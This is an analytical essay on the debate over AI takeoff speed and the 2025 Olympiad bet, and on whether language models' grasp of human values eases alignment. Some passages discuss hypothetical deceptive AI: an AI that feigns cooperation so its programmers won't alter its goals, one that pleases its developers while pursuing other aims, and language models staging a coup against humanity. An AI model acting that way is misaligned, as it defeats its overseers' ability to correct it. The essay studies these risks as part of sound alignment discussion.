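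In discussing self-improvement, Christiano suggested asking how long any given AI would need to FOOM without human help. He guessed that this time might halve every year. At that rate, an AI that could FOOM in two years would exist about 13 years before one that could do it in two hours, so the slower FOOM would be over long before the faster one became possible. Yudkowsky agreed that the two-year AI would come first, but not that it would come more than two years earlier. He thought GPT-3 would never FOOM, however long it ran. Cotra said both men thought the time would at some point drop from infinity to a finite number, but Yudkowsky expected that number to be small, while Christiano expected it to be large and then shrink. Christiano said this was probably the main disagreement.

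Even Christiano's smooth takeoff ends quickly. In simplified form, AI's output doubles once a year while humans do the research. After AI takes over the research, the next doubling takes six months, the one after that three months, and so on, for a total of twelve months. Cotra also noticed the overlap with Yudkowsky, who had once said that AI could take a couple of years to go from subhuman to superhuman if its progress resembled the scaling of AlphaGo. Christiano believed roughly the same. The two therefore disagreed less about how long the final stage would take than about how much AI would have done before it.

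They also disagreed about how common big jumps are. Go programs had been gaining about 200 Elo points a year, and AlphaZero was some 3,200 points above the best system of 2012, which is sixteen years of progress in about five. After allowing for better hardware and flaws in the ratings, Christiano conceded that AlphaZero was about ten years ahead of the trend; he had first said five. He attributed the jump to how little money and effort had gone into Go before DeepMind arrived. He expected such jumps to become rarer as AI became a huge industry, because competitors would already have made the easy improvements.

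Yudkowsky answered that important inventions often come from a corner of a large field where few people have invested, as the Wright brothers' airplane did, and that the dangerous AI could be a strange prototype off to one side of a trillion-dollar industry. When Christiano described a future in which AI companies invest and earn trillions before superintelligence, Yudkowsky said it sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. The next day he allowed that the road to general AI might lie in the direction of some existing gold rush. He found it a little less plausible that it would lie right at the center of one, and thought everybody would die in that case too.

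The industry has since moved closer to what Christiano predicted. Companies are rushing to invest in language models and profit from them, and the leaders are also the companies closest to general AI. Yudkowsky could still be right about the last step to general AI if it comes from a different kind of system.

### What each of them saw in language models

In 2021 the most useful new language model was Codex, an OpenAI system that wrote computer code. Yudkowsky thought it had "suddenly popped into existence" at a surprisingly high level, because he believed the next-best coding assistant was useless. Christiano thought Codex itself was still nearly worthless, but that it was an early version of something that would improve steadily with each increase in scale. He expected "crappy coding assistants", then slightly less crappy ones, which would greatly speed up programming well before the end.

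He thought revenue might quickly reach something under $10 million a year and then double annually, which would put it below $320 million after five doublings. Sales of AI coding tools have grown much faster than that, so he seems to have been right that the assistants would improve gradually but too cautious about the pace. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years or if it took a massive leap within two. The assistants' gradual improvement therefore didn't contradict him, but he can't claim to have expected it.

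Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about GPT-3 in the same way. Yudkowsky, who had already claimed its generality as a victory over Hanson, said that a group of abilities had seemed to emerge at once between GPT-2 and GPT-3. Christiano pointed out that OpenAI had spent about a hundred times as much on GPT-3 and that it was "still really dumb". Yudkowsky asked whether the transformer design would show up as a jump on a graph of model performance. Christiano said not really, because the design had helped about as much as continuing to make models larger.

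In the comments on Alexander's essay, Matthew Barnett showed that the GPT models had mostly continued an existing trend in perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error. Gwern objected that nobody could have predicted that a model scoring 0.90 on a related measure would be largely useless and one scoring 0.80 would be useful. Yudkowsky called the gradualist argument a "shell game", in which people point to a smooth trend in an underlying measure and then promise smooth progress in abilities, which had in fact jumped. Christiano replied that he would happily predict visible effects too, whether in money, jobs or any benchmark Yudkowsky named, and that he was skeptical if Yudkowsky couldn't name one.

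Alexander shows how both could be right with the example of an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. When it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a minor paper about a benchmark, but when it goes from 66 to 200 at the same growth rate, it transforms society. On this account, a smooth curve is evidence about its next point, but it doesn't help much in predicting when a particular ability will appear unless somebody has worked out where on the curve that ability lies.

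### The Olympiad bet

Christiano repeatedly asked Yudkowsky for a prediction that would test their disagreement before the end of the world, and they had great trouble finding one. Yudkowsky named some events that he thought were more likely if Christiano was right, such as companies spending $10 trillion on training a single model, but Christiano didn't expect that either. Christiano offered a 25% chance of four consecutive years of economic growth above 10% before 2045, but Yudkowsky could hardly win such a bet until it was too late to matter.

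In November 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano found that they disagreed about how soon an AI could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly high-school contest of six problems worth seven points each. A reader mentioned that Metaculus gave AI about an 8% chance of winning gold by 2025. Yudkowsky said his own estimate was at least 16%. Christiano at first thought 2025 was totally out of reach, but he raised his estimate to 8% after looking up old problems and the scores needed for medals. In some years four complete solutions are enough for gold, so an AI might win if it got a lucky set of problems. He gave an AI only a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem.

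Christiano published the terms in February 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Yudkowsky would win if an AI built before the contest earned a gold at the IMO in any year from 2022 to 2025, under the contest's time limits. They staked only their credibility. A silver or bronze would not count, because Christiano thought those considerably more likely. One reader, who had served on the jury of a similar contest, told him that a gold was much easier than his numbers implied, because a program could solve most geometry problems by brute-force algebra. On the 2015 problems, such a program might have scored 35 points while making no progress on the hardest one.

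In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced that its systems had reached silver level by solving four of the six problems. *AI achieves silver medal standard* notes that some solutions took up to three days, while contestants have four and a half hours for three problems. Before the 2025 contest, Christiano explained in a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* how he would judge the result. He would count only complete solutions and would require the company to choose its software and settings before seeing the problems. He would accept the company's own grading if it looked defensible.

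OpenAI announced a gold-level score on 19 July 2025. In *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted the company's researchers, who said an experimental reasoning model worked through two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet access and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Google followed two days later. Its model scored 35 out of 42, the same as OpenAI's, according to Willison (2025) in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. Both models solved problems one to five and failed on the sixth. A later comment under Christiano's post says that the market resolved to yes, "with Paul confirming". Yudkowsky had won the bet, and Bensinger cited it that same year. The 2025 contest did not disprove Christiano's separate doubt about the hardest problem.

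### How much the bet was worth

Yudkowsky had given an AI winning gold twice the probability that Christiano had, so the result doubles the odds of Yudkowsky's view relative to Christiano's. Christiano called this one bit of credit. If no AI had won gold, the odds would have shifted toward Christiano's view by a factor of 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1, which is an eighth of a bit.

Suppose someone had a 30% credence in a fast takeoff and treated it as identical to Yudkowsky's view. Doubling their odds from about 0.43 (0.3/0.7) to 0.86 would raise that credence to 46%. This is the largest update the bet could support by that route, since a person's luck with one forecast is only loosely connected to their theory. Each man had thought about the question for a few hours at most. One reader suggested factors of 1.05 and 1.005 instead. Multiplying the odds by 1.05 would raise the credence from 30% to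 31%. Christiano largely agreed, and moved his remark about doubling Yudkowsky's weight to a footnote, where he said it would also be reasonable not to update much.

Yet in the same post he wrote that a gold might raise his own probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. That would multiply the odds by 2.3, slightly more than the factor the bet itself gives. Together with his 8% for a gold, it implies that he thought a gold about 13% likely if a hard takeoff was coming and 6% likely if not. He also expected a gold to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, doubling the odds. He therefore saw a gold as about equally strong evidence for an earlier date and for a more abrupt rise.

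He made the second change because a gold would suggest that takeoff depends on social facts and engineering effort, rather than on "a slow march of smooth ML scaling". This is in tension with another part of the post, where he wrote that the result would be weak evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because so few people had worked on theorem proving. Progress in a small, neglected field can jump when a large company takes an interest, as happened with Go. If much of AI is like that, the case for smooth progress is weaker, but AI research itself is a very crowded field.

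Christiano had thought that if an AI won gold, it would probably be a more traditional theorem prover in a year with convenient problems. That fits the 2024 silver quite well. The 2025 winners, however, were general language models, which came from the most heavily funded line of AI research in the world, and OpenAI's researchers stressed that they had not used narrow methods made for the contest. The result was therefore strong evidence that AI was ahead of Christiano's schedule, but weaker evidence than he had anticipated that progress comes in jumps from unexpected places. That is a good reason to stop well short of 50%.

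Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) gives another reason for caution. The five problems the models solved were no harder than problems AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything AI had managed. The contest happened to have no problems in between, where a new ability would have shown. Thirty-five points was just enough for a gold, so if the models had solved one fewer problem, Christiano would have won the bet on almost the same evidence about AI.

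Christiano does not appear to have published a new probability of a hard takeoff since the bet was settled. The closest he came was a comment before the 2025 contest that public progress in mathematics over the previous four years had been "near the 90th percentile" of what he expected. This is a concession from the slow-takeoff side about timing. He did not say that progress had been more abrupt than he expected.

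### Which side each fact favors

The early arrival of capable AI counts against Christiano's schedule, and on the Olympiad it counts for Yudkowsky, who gave the higher probability. By itself it favors neither side on abruptness, because AI can arrive early through either gradual or sudden progress. One reader of the bet, trying to remember the disagreement, thought people had conflated late AI with smooth takeoff because Christiano seemed to believe in both. Early arrival does make Christiano's test for a smooth takeoff harder to meet, since the sooner AI takes over AI research, the less time the economy has for a four-year doubling.

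Smooth scaling curves favor Christiano, but only moderately. He predicted them, while Yudkowsky said the underlying trends might stay smooth right up to the end of the world. If Christiano's view gave smooth curves a 95% chance and Yudkowsky's gave them 70%, seeing them multiplies the odds in Christiano's favor by less than 1.4. AI's long stay near human level is better evidence for Christiano. He told Yudkowsky in 2021 that AI would probably move slowly through the human range on many tasks, about a year and a half before Yudkowsky admitted to Patel that GPT-4 was lingering there. Yudkowsky had allowed for "a very weird 2-year or 3-month period" of half-genius systems, but he didn't commit to expecting one.

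Sudden gains on particular tasks, of which GPT-3's arithmetic was an early example, support Yudkowsky's point that smooth curves leave people unprepared for what AI can do next. But some of these jumps come from how people score results. Between 2024 and 2025, the best AI result at the Mathematical Olympiad rose from silver to gold, but the score rose from 28 points to 35, a difference of one problem. The larger changes were that solving time fell from days to hours and general systems replaced specialized ones. Neither man had made a clear enough prediction about task-level jumps for these cases to be strong evidence for either side.

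There is no evidence yet of the abrupt jump that matters most to Yudkowsky. His view allows for more than one logistic curve. Language models could follow a smooth curve part of the way, and then a new kind of system, or an AI that had taken over its own research, could start an abrupt one. Until that happened, progress would look the same as if it were going to stay smooth all the way to the top. The smooth progress of the past six years shows that AI can do a great deal before any such jump, more than Yudkowsky expected, but it can't rule one out.

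Christiano's economic test is also still open, since world output has not yet doubled within any four-year period. He could even fail it after a takeoff that was smooth until its last year. If AI took over AI research before the economy had grown at 19% a year for four years, and the doublings then followed his own schedule of six months, three months and so on, world output might double in one year before it had first doubled over four.

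## The dispute over GPT-4's understanding of human values

Yudkowsky's concessions about GPT-4 concerned how capable AI would become and how quickly. Critics also wanted MIRI to make a concession about alignment, the problem of getting an AI to do what people want. GPT-4 gave sensible answers to moral questions and usually did what its users meant, and the critics thought MIRI had led people to expect otherwise. Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger all declined to make this concession, though each granted a smaller point.

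Much of the dispute is about a parable from 2007, Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. In it, a device called the Outcome Pump resets time until whatever its owner specifies happens. The owner's elderly mother is inside a burning building. The Pump does not accept English, so the owner gives it her photograph and sets it to favor futures in which she is farther from the building's center. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If the owner rules out explosions, the mother falls from a window and breaks her neck. Each added condition still omits other things the owner cares about, such as her health, her state of mind and the family dog. Yudkowsky concluded that no safe wish is smaller than "an entire human morality".

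### Barnett's argument

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett began by agreeing that MIRI had never expected AI to be ignorant of human values. He focused on what MIRI called value identification, which Arbital, an online reference work on alignment, defined as "pinpointing valuable outcomes to an advanced agent" and telling them apart from others. Barnett took this to mean producing an explicit function V, where V(x) gives the value of any outcome x about as well as an ordinary person would. An AI could know what people value but lie about it or keep silent, leaving nobody with a usable V.

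His argument has four premises:

1. MIRI saw two hard problems, which were specifying V and getting an AI to maximize V.
2. MIRI thought V was hard to specify because human values are complex.
3. GPT-4 comes close to being such a function, since anyone can describe an outcome to it and get back a reasonable judgment.
4. Ordinary human judgment is good enough, because the parable is about the judgments "you would make", and those are already in an ordinary person's head.

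Barnett concluded that V was easier to obtain than MIRI had thought, and that MIRI should therefore consider alignment somewhat easier too, even if making an AI care about V was as hard as ever.

He relied on a 2017 talk by Soares to show that MIRI saw two problems. Soares retold the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called this a "pretty realistic" picture of AI. The first difficulty, he said, was that Mickey's instructions left out other things Mickey cared about. He said the critical work was mostly in designing a process for an AI to learn what people value, and in correctly connecting the AI's choices to what it learned.

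To show that MIRI thought V was hard to obtain, Barnett cited a 2016 paper in which Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". He also cited a 2016 talk in which Yudkowsky used a fable about programmers who build an AI to maximize smiles to explain why alignment is hard. He quoted another Arbital article, which he assumed was Yudkowsky's. Its author wished for a function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns "our true intended notion of value V", and thought having one would probably solve the whole problem.

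### The replies

MIRI had partly answered this argument before GPT-4 came out. In *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, Soares and Bensinger wrote that "we too predict" that GPT-3 will readily give acceptable answers to simple word problems about ethics, and that they had never thought the difficulty lay there. They were writing on behalf of MIRI as a whole, but Yudkowsky did not write the post. Soares outlined and edited it, and Bensinger wrote it up. The LessWrong page on *Recursive self-improvement* lists it under Soares's name, dated 12 June 2022.

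GPT-3 had been out for two years by then, so this was hardly a prediction. Soares also remembered telling people from OpenAI or Anthropic, in late 2021 or early 2022, that ethical questions would be no harder for language models than other questions. A reader pointed out that Barnett was comparing 2023 with 2007, and that Soares could have changed his mind in between.

In the comments on Barnett's essay, Yudkowsky wrote that he had not thought at any point since 1996 that a superintelligence would have trouble predicting what people approve of. He said the parable is about how much information has to get into an AI's preferences, not its predictions. Getting it into the predictions, he argued, helps no more than smoother ball bearings help someone build a perpetual motion machine. Barnett replied that he had explicitly disowned the claim Yudkowsky was rebutting.

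In 2024 Yudkowsky used 13,333 bits as an illustrative figure for the amount of information, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. He thought any number between a hundred and a billion would pose much the same problem. The chance of answering all 13,333 questions correctly by tossing a coin is 2^−13,333, or about one in 10^4,014. Yudkowsky added that he was making no claim in the parable about how hard it is to put the bits in.

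Soares thought ethical quizzes test the wrong ability. It is easy to know to call 911 if Alice is in labor and your car has a flat tire. The hard part is "singling out concepts that are robustly worth optimizing for". He said ordinary people cannot do this directly either, at least not in a form that one could connect to a superintelligence. He estimated that the whole question of what to aim an AI at makes up less than 20% of the alignment problem.

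Barnett asked Soares to name something that people can do but models still could not do by, say, 2028. Soares proposed training a model only on data up through 1990 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He did not expect the model to invent an idea like Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", which roughly means aiming for what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer. This test would measure originality more than moral judgment, and Soares called it only tangentially relevant.

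Bensinger asked what anyone gains by consulting an AI about right and wrong when people could always consult each other. Others replied that a person is slow, lacks context and is less intelligent than the superintelligence they would be advising. A model can judge enormous numbers of cases cheaply. Barnett mainly wanted to use those judgments as the reward for training a more capable system. He accepted that a V only as good as human judgment might fail when a superintelligence pushed it to extremes, and that this problem would need a separate solution.

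### Knowing, stating and acting

Part of the confusion arose because Barnett and MIRI were drawing different distinctions. Yudkowsky distinguished an AI knowing what people value from wanting it, while Barnett distinguished knowing it from being able to state it on request. Bensinger at first saw no difference between knowing and stating. He found Barnett's explanation helpful but still thought that an explicit V, a function representing human values, would solve little of the alignment problem.

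Learning about human values is different from stating them, because developers can't use judgments that a model doesn't output. GPT-4 had learned a great deal about human values and expressed it in its answers, which is most of what Barnett's third premise requires. However, OpenAI had trained it to give answers that people rate highly. One commenter objected that its judgments are therefore still a proxy for human values, and that a system optimizing hard for them might exploit the places where the two differ.

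Models also act on what they know. In the 2024 exchange, a commenter observed that when models trained to follow instructions understand a request, they mostly do what the user wanted, within the limits of text. Barnett agreed, and he made this point central to his case when he looked back on his essay a year after writing it. He wrote that around 2015, people on LessWrong commonly expected an AI to pursue a slightly wrong goal to its literal extreme, which language models usually don't do. This argument is better than the one about V because the distinction between prediction and preference does not answer it, since a model that fills the cauldron and stops has done more than predict what Mickey wants.

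Good behavior in ordinary use doesn't show what a system would do with far more power or in situations unlike its training. One defender of MIRI's view granted that current models do care about people's preferences, but said the problem had always been to make powerful AIs care robustly. Another argued that reality "bites back" against false beliefs but not against wrong preferences. An AI that reasons badly about physics will make errors in many other fields, and training will correct them. But an AI that wants only to calculate digits of pi, and expects to calculate more of them by pleasing its developers, would earn the same rewards as an AI that shares their goals.

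A critic replied that developers choose the rewards, so training can penalize bad conduct as reliably as it penalizes bad arithmetic. That is true of conduct the training covers, but the AI in this example behaves perfectly in those cases. Neither side had direct evidence about whether training tends to produce such an AI.

One commenter suggested that GPT-4 might get around the 13,333 bits, since a program could call GPT and ask it what is good, and that instruction takes very few bits. Barnett accepted this as a fair summary of his side. Bensinger answered that an instruction to dial a random phone number and ask whoever picks up is just as short. A more technical reply was that a better understanding of the world makes every goal easier to specify, including bad ones. Suppose training favors simpler goals, and each extra bit halves a goal's odds. If the intended goal takes 1,030 bits and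 a bad goal that earns the same reward takes 1,000, the odds against the intended goal are 2^30 to one, or about a billion to one. If better understanding reduces the two goals to 50 and 20 bits, the odds stay the same because the difference is still 30 bits.

In this model, understanding human values helps with alignment only if it narrows the gap between the two goals. Nobody has measured that gap in a real system. The calculation shows that GPT-4's moral knowledge does not necessarily make alignment easier, but it gives no reason to think the gap is large.

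### What the older texts support

The older texts clearly support MIRI on whether a superintelligence would understand people. In a technical agenda that Barnett himself quoted, MIRI's researchers wrote that it is "not sufficient" to build a system smart enough to work out the intended goals. They compared such a system to people who understand the evolutionary purpose of sex and use contraception anyway. The abstract of Soares's 2016 paper gives the same warning. In the fable about smiles, the AI talks with its programmers in English, realizes that they would object to its plan to alter people's brains, and behaves reassuringly so that they will not change its goals.

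The texts support Barnett's view that MIRI regarded specifying values as a problem in its own right. Bensinger doubted that MIRI had ever considered an explicit V an important part of alignment, which is hard to reconcile with the Arbital article's remark about solving the whole problem. He also recalled that MIRI adopted the term "value specification" in 2014 for "a smallish but nontrivial part" of alignment. So Barnett was right that there were two problems, but MIRI may always have thought value specification was much the smaller one. GPT-4 also falls well short of the function sought in the Arbital article, which takes raw physics as input and returns exactly the right values.

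Yudkowsky's parable of the Outcome Pump is ambiguous. Many readers took it as a story about AIs without common sense, and he added a note in May 2024 to reject that reading. The text partly supports him, since the Pump is not an AI or anything else that could understand a wish. But he also compared the Pump to genies of varying intelligence, so readers had reason to apply the lesson to AI.

The broom example is also ambiguous. Bensinger, who had worked on MIRI's write-ups of it, said it was meant to show how strangely hard it is to formally describe an agent that fills a bucket without doing harm. But a commenter remembered MIRI saying repeatedly that nobody knew how to direct a general AI to do simple everyday tasks safely. GPT-4 is evidence against the commenter's version of the claim, if that is what MIRI meant.

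Soares's remark about extracting preferences looks less favorable to Barnett in context. Soares was discussing how to find the part of an AI's model of the world that represents a person's preferences, and how to keep track of it as the AI comes to model that person as cells, atoms and finally quantum fields. People can ask GPT-4 for moral advice without doing either.

GPT-4 also does not show that human values are simple. One reader noted that Yudkowsky had traced these values to the human genome. The reader estimated that GPT-4 is about a thousand times larger than the genome. A model of that size has plenty of room for complex values. The reader thought it would be more surprising if a very small model represented them accurately.

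### Understanding that came early

MIRI's replies about superintelligence don't address the AI systems that would come before it. One commenter told Yudkowsky that everyone agreed a superintelligence would understand human concepts, and that the dispute was only about what AI would understand before then. Barnett suspected that MIRI had expected AI to master language only just before it reached general intelligence, when it would be too late to use that ability for alignment.

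A 2010 exchange suggests that Yudkowsky saw understanding language as a late achievement for AI. Someone wrote that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English", and Yudkowsky replied, "Well said." The writer had compared the step from one to the other to the few decades between chess programs that could make legal moves and programs that beat grandmasters, so the remark has not yet been proved wrong.

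A reader of Soares and Bensinger's post found a more telling passage. In it, Yudkowsky doubted that people could rely on an AI to tell them the effects of its plans, because it might not know which effects mattered to them. For instance, an AI that did not know music was valuable might not mention that a plan would destroy somebody's music collection. The reader took this to be about AIs weak enough to be safe, and thought GPT-3 already understood enough to recognize such effects. Soares agreed that GPT-3 could solve problems of this sort, but did not think this undermined the argument, which he read, "perhaps ahistorically", as a claim about how hard it is to specify exactly what one wants.

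Bensinger made the clearest concession. He wrote that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted that AI would reach the language ability of GPT-3 or GPT-4 "so early", before it could match people in general science, and he called this "an update to some of our models of AI". Yudkowsky likewise said they had not expected GPT-4, and that intermediate stages are harder to predict than endpoints. He had given Patel a similar explanation for misjudging how long AI would stay near human level. Both men were surprised that an AI understood human values while it was still too weak to be dangerous, not that an AI could understand them at all.

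The timing matters because an AI has to understand human values before anyone can train it to care about them. If only dangerously capable AIs could understand human values, that understanding would come too late. Since it came early, developers can make it a target of training, or have a weaker model check a stronger one. The commenter who raised this in 2024 warned that such training might still produce an AI that only pretends to care, but wanted Yudkowsky to acknowledge that the situation had changed.

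The year before, Yudkowsky had called the possibility that language models would be central to AI "a small update in favor of alignment success", because readable sentences might then play an essential part in an AI's thinking. MIRI had explored that idea in its Visible Thoughts Project. But he considered the success of deep learning in general "a huge update against", because nobody can see how such systems work. He also doubted that a model's knowledge of everyday morality would help much, because he would first want a superintelligence to value having little impact and accepting correction, which are not ordinary human values. A critic replied that people have written about those ideas too, so models can learn them. Soares granted that one old reason for pessimism, that an AI might develop with hardly any exposure to humanity, does not apply to language models.

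MIRI therefore changed its view of when AI would understand people, but hardly changed its view of why alignment is hard. Barnett allowed that this could be consistent if MIRI had always expected the problems to start far above GPT-4's level, and he asked Yudkowsky to specify that level. For example, he asked whether it would contradict Yudkowsky's theory if a model outperformed 99% of people on months-long computer tasks, carried out instructions as intended and let its users shut it down. Without an answer to a question like this, defenders of the theory can always explain a more capable model's good behavior by saying that it is not yet capable enough for the problems to appear.

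## Admissions by researchers other than Yudkowsky

Other people who expected an abrupt takeoff have also described what they failed to see about language models, though at less length than Yudkowsky. Their admissions matter because a mistake that only Yudkowsky made might be better evidence about him than about his theory. The best known of them is Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford for nearly twenty years. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now studies the safety of brain-like AI at the Astera Institute, has made a narrower but more precise admission, and Soares has granted one small point.

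### What Bostrom's book led readers to expect

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the idea of an intelligence explosion to a wide audience. It classifies takeoffs by how long AI takes to get from human level to superintelligence. Minutes to days is fast, months to years is moderate, and decades or centuries is slow. Bostrom considered a slow takeoff improbable and thought a takeoff would probably be explosive once it began. A five-year takeoff is moderate on his scale, although most people in the later debate would call it slow.

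He summarized the dynamics in one equation. The rate at which a system's intelligence I grows equals the optimization power O, meaning the skilled effort that goes into improving it, divided by the recalcitrance R, meaning how strongly the system resists improvement:

dI/dt = O/R.

As long as people supply most of the effort to improve an AI, progress can be gradual. Once the AI supplies most of it, the effort grows with the AI's intelligence. If the effort is then proportional to intelligence and the difficulty of improvement stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If the difficulty falls, intelligence grows even faster.

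The equation allows for several years of smooth progress before AI takes over its own improvement, so language models have not refuted it. They do provide some evidence about recalcitrance. Prediction error has taken steadily more compute to reduce, so recalcitrance, measured this way, has been rising. If optimization power and recalcitrance both double every year, their ratio stays the same and intelligence grows by a fixed amount each year, which is unfavorable to an explosion. But small cuts in error have sometimes brought large gains in what models can do, so a measure based on useful work might show recalcitrance rising more slowly, or not at all.

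Bostrom was less definite about dates. When his publisher, Oxford University Press (2014), asked how long people had before a machine became superintelligent, he answered, "Nobody knows." He could therefore be surprised by how early capable AI arrived without retracting much of his book.

Bostrom gave his clearest expectation about systems that talk like people when The New Republic asked him whether the world would ever look like the film *Her* (2013). In the film, people befriend operating systems that seem smarter than ordinary humans but do little except talk. Bostrom thought this made no sense as a forecast. If AI could perform at that level, he said, employers would copy it, and it would be doing "all the law work, all the journalism, all the medicine".

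Language models have since held long, knowledgeable conversations with millions of people, and employers have not handed all of those professions over to them. Bostrom could fairly reply that the systems in the film are more capable than GPT-4 was, since he was talking about AI that outperforms people, not AI that merely converses well. But his answer left out the possibility that fluent conversation would arrive years before the other abilities a lawyer or doctor needs, which fits the old expectation that an AI's general abilities would arrive nearly all together.

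### What Bostrom has said since

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) could not have described how today's models work, because the key paper behind GPT appeared three years later, in 2017 (Quillette, 2024). Bostrom has mostly said that he is impressed. He told the London Standard, in remarks quoted by Futurism, that he was "quite impressed by the speed of developments" of the past several years and thought the world was on track towards artificial general intelligence. In those remarks, he did not identify anything he had got wrong.

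Bostrom was more specific in a 2025 podcast interview, Young and Profiting's *How Entrepreneurs Can Win in an AI-Dominated World*. He said it looked as if people had "possibly figured out a large component of the secret sauce" that makes the human brain capable of general learning. He thought large transformers show many of the same forms of generality as the brain, and he saw no reason to think they had hit a ceiling. He did not present this as a change of mind, though it would be a substantial one for anyone who had expected general AI to require a further deep insight. His book had considered several routes to superintelligence without depending on any of them.

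Bostrom's most direct statement about takeoff comes from another podcast, The Win-Win Podcast's *Utopia, Superintelligence and Digital Minds*, which he recorded with Liv Boeree around the time of his 2024 book *Deep Utopia*. According to a listener's paraphrase, his estimate of when advanced AI would arrive had narrowed towards the earlier dates, which was "not a huge surprise, but a bit faster", and slow and medium-speed takeoffs had become more credible relative to fast ones. The listener recommended hearing the original and added that Bostrom would not want to overstate any of this.

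The second change is a concession about takeoff, but its size depends on how he was using the terms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he once gave a fast takeoff 50%, a moderate one 40% and a slow one 10%, and now gives them 35%, 50% and 15%. He would have moved in the direction he described, but on the scale in his book he would still put 85% on AI going from human level to superintelligence in years or less. If he was using the terms as Christiano does, the same remark would put him much further from his old position.

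In the 2025 interview he still held that the first result of human-level AI would be that "we would soon develop super intelligence", and he did not think progress would suddenly stop at human level. His reasons predate language models. A brain has to fit inside a skull, while a data center can be as large as a warehouse, and transistors switch at least ten million times as fast as neurons fire. These are good reasons to think that AI can rise far above human level, but they are little help in judging whether that will take a month or ten years.

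Bostrom also fit language models into his existing categories. He has long distinguished oracles, which answer questions, from genies, which carry out a task and then wait for another, and sovereigns, which pursue an open-ended goal on their own. He said on Young and Profiting that language models had in effect been oracles, and he gave OpenAI's coding agent Codex, then about a week old, as an example of a system that carries out tasks. When the host called the three categories "levels", Bostrom corrected this to "types". But the first two have arrived in order and with modest abilities, so people have had years of experience with weak oracles before anybody has built a powerful one, which an explosive takeoff would not have allowed.

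### Byrnes and the question he had not asked

Byrnes began writing about AI safety around the time GPT-2 came out, and wrote a few posts about what would happen if a later GPT became dangerous. He does not remember having a strong opinion on whether one would. As he learned more about the brain, he came to believe that dangerous AI would need to be built around reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. He did not count the reward-based fine-tuning that developers applied to chatbots at the time, because it was only a finishing step.

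In 2023 a LessWrong reader asked Byrnes whether GPT-4 had surprised him. Byrnes answered that he still firmly believed, for several theoretical reasons, that language models were worse than other possible kinds of AI. But he now said that even if they were not the most powerful kind, "maybe they're still powerful enough to launch a successful coup against humanity". He wrote, "I hadn't really thought about that possibility until last month."

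Byrnes had been arguing that language models could never become as capable as brain-like AI could. This left a gap in his reasoning, because language models could fall short of brain-like AI and still be capable enough to overpower humanity. He still expected them not to reach that level, but he was no longer confident enough to argue against other people's preparations.

He said his friends had influenced him more than GPT-4 had. They were sensible people who had spent much more time with language models and thought the models were rapidly approaching a turning point, and he took that seriously. He had hardly used GPT-4 for anything but copyediting, and allowed that he might be bad at prompting it. He also described his record as a forecaster of AI as basically nonexistent, so his admission concerns a possibility he had overlooked rather than a failed forecast.

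Another participant in the discussion had predicted in 2015 that neural networks not very different from those of the time could scale all the way, given enough computing power. Even so, GPT-4's gains carried over to practical tasks somewhat better than this person had expected.

On 23 June 2025 Byrnes published *Foom & Doom 1*, which defends a sudden takeoff that begins with a small group. He does not think this requires recursive self-improvement. He expects somebody to discover a learning algorithm closer to the brain's, which would reach human level on something like a single gaming graphics card, even when training from scratch. One reader objected that the brain has about 100 trillion connections. At one byte each, these would take up 100 terabytes, roughly 3,000 times the memory of the best gaming cards of 2025.

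In the essay, Byrnes concedes to Christiano's side that very profitable technologies rarely make sudden leaps that somebody could have made years earlier, though he offers wheeled suitcases and the original Bitcoin as exceptions. He also argues that people can take a long time to find a simple idea, pointing to the Riemann hypothesis, which had resisted mathematicians despite a million-dollar prize and might still turn out to have an elegant proof. He expected language models to help find the new algorithm only in the way that search engines and software libraries help researchers. That is harder to believe now that agents do skilled technical work unaided for long stretches. In any case, he mainly cared about what would happen after the discovery, whoever made it.

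Byrnes has not softened his view of where language models will stop. In *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*, Shapira introduces him as someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 90% yet expects language models to plateau before they become truly dangerous. In the essay, Byrnes says he thinks they will never found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human intervention. Yudkowsky has not offered so firm a limit since GPT-4. Byrnes added that he could be wrong and that people would probably find out quite soon.

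### Soares's narrower point

Soares has been more guarded. In an answer about language models and superintelligence published in 2025, he and Yudkowsky mention limits that "people" used to see in these models, but they do not say that Soares himself believed in those limits.

His one concession came in the dispute over human values, where he granted that language models did not develop in isolation from humanity. The point concerned how AI came to know about people, and he drew no conclusion from it about the speed of takeoff.

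### Where the admissions overlap

| | Earlier view | What he granted | What he kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Takeoff would probably be explosive | Progress was a bit faster than expected, and slower takeoffs are now more credible | Superintelligence would soon follow human-level AI |
| Byrnes | Dangerous AI needs reinforcement learning at its center | He had not considered that less powerful language models might be dangerous enough | A new kind of AI will take off abruptly |
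| Soares | AI might develop with hardly any exposure to humanity | This does not apply to language models | Human-level generality would probably lead quickly to superintelligence |

The three do not agree about scaling. Bostrom thinks people have possibly found a large part of the brain's "secret sauce", while Byrnes uses the same phrase for something in the cortex that he thinks language models lack. Bostrom has ended up closer to the people who build language models than to Byrnes on whether general AI needs a new insight.

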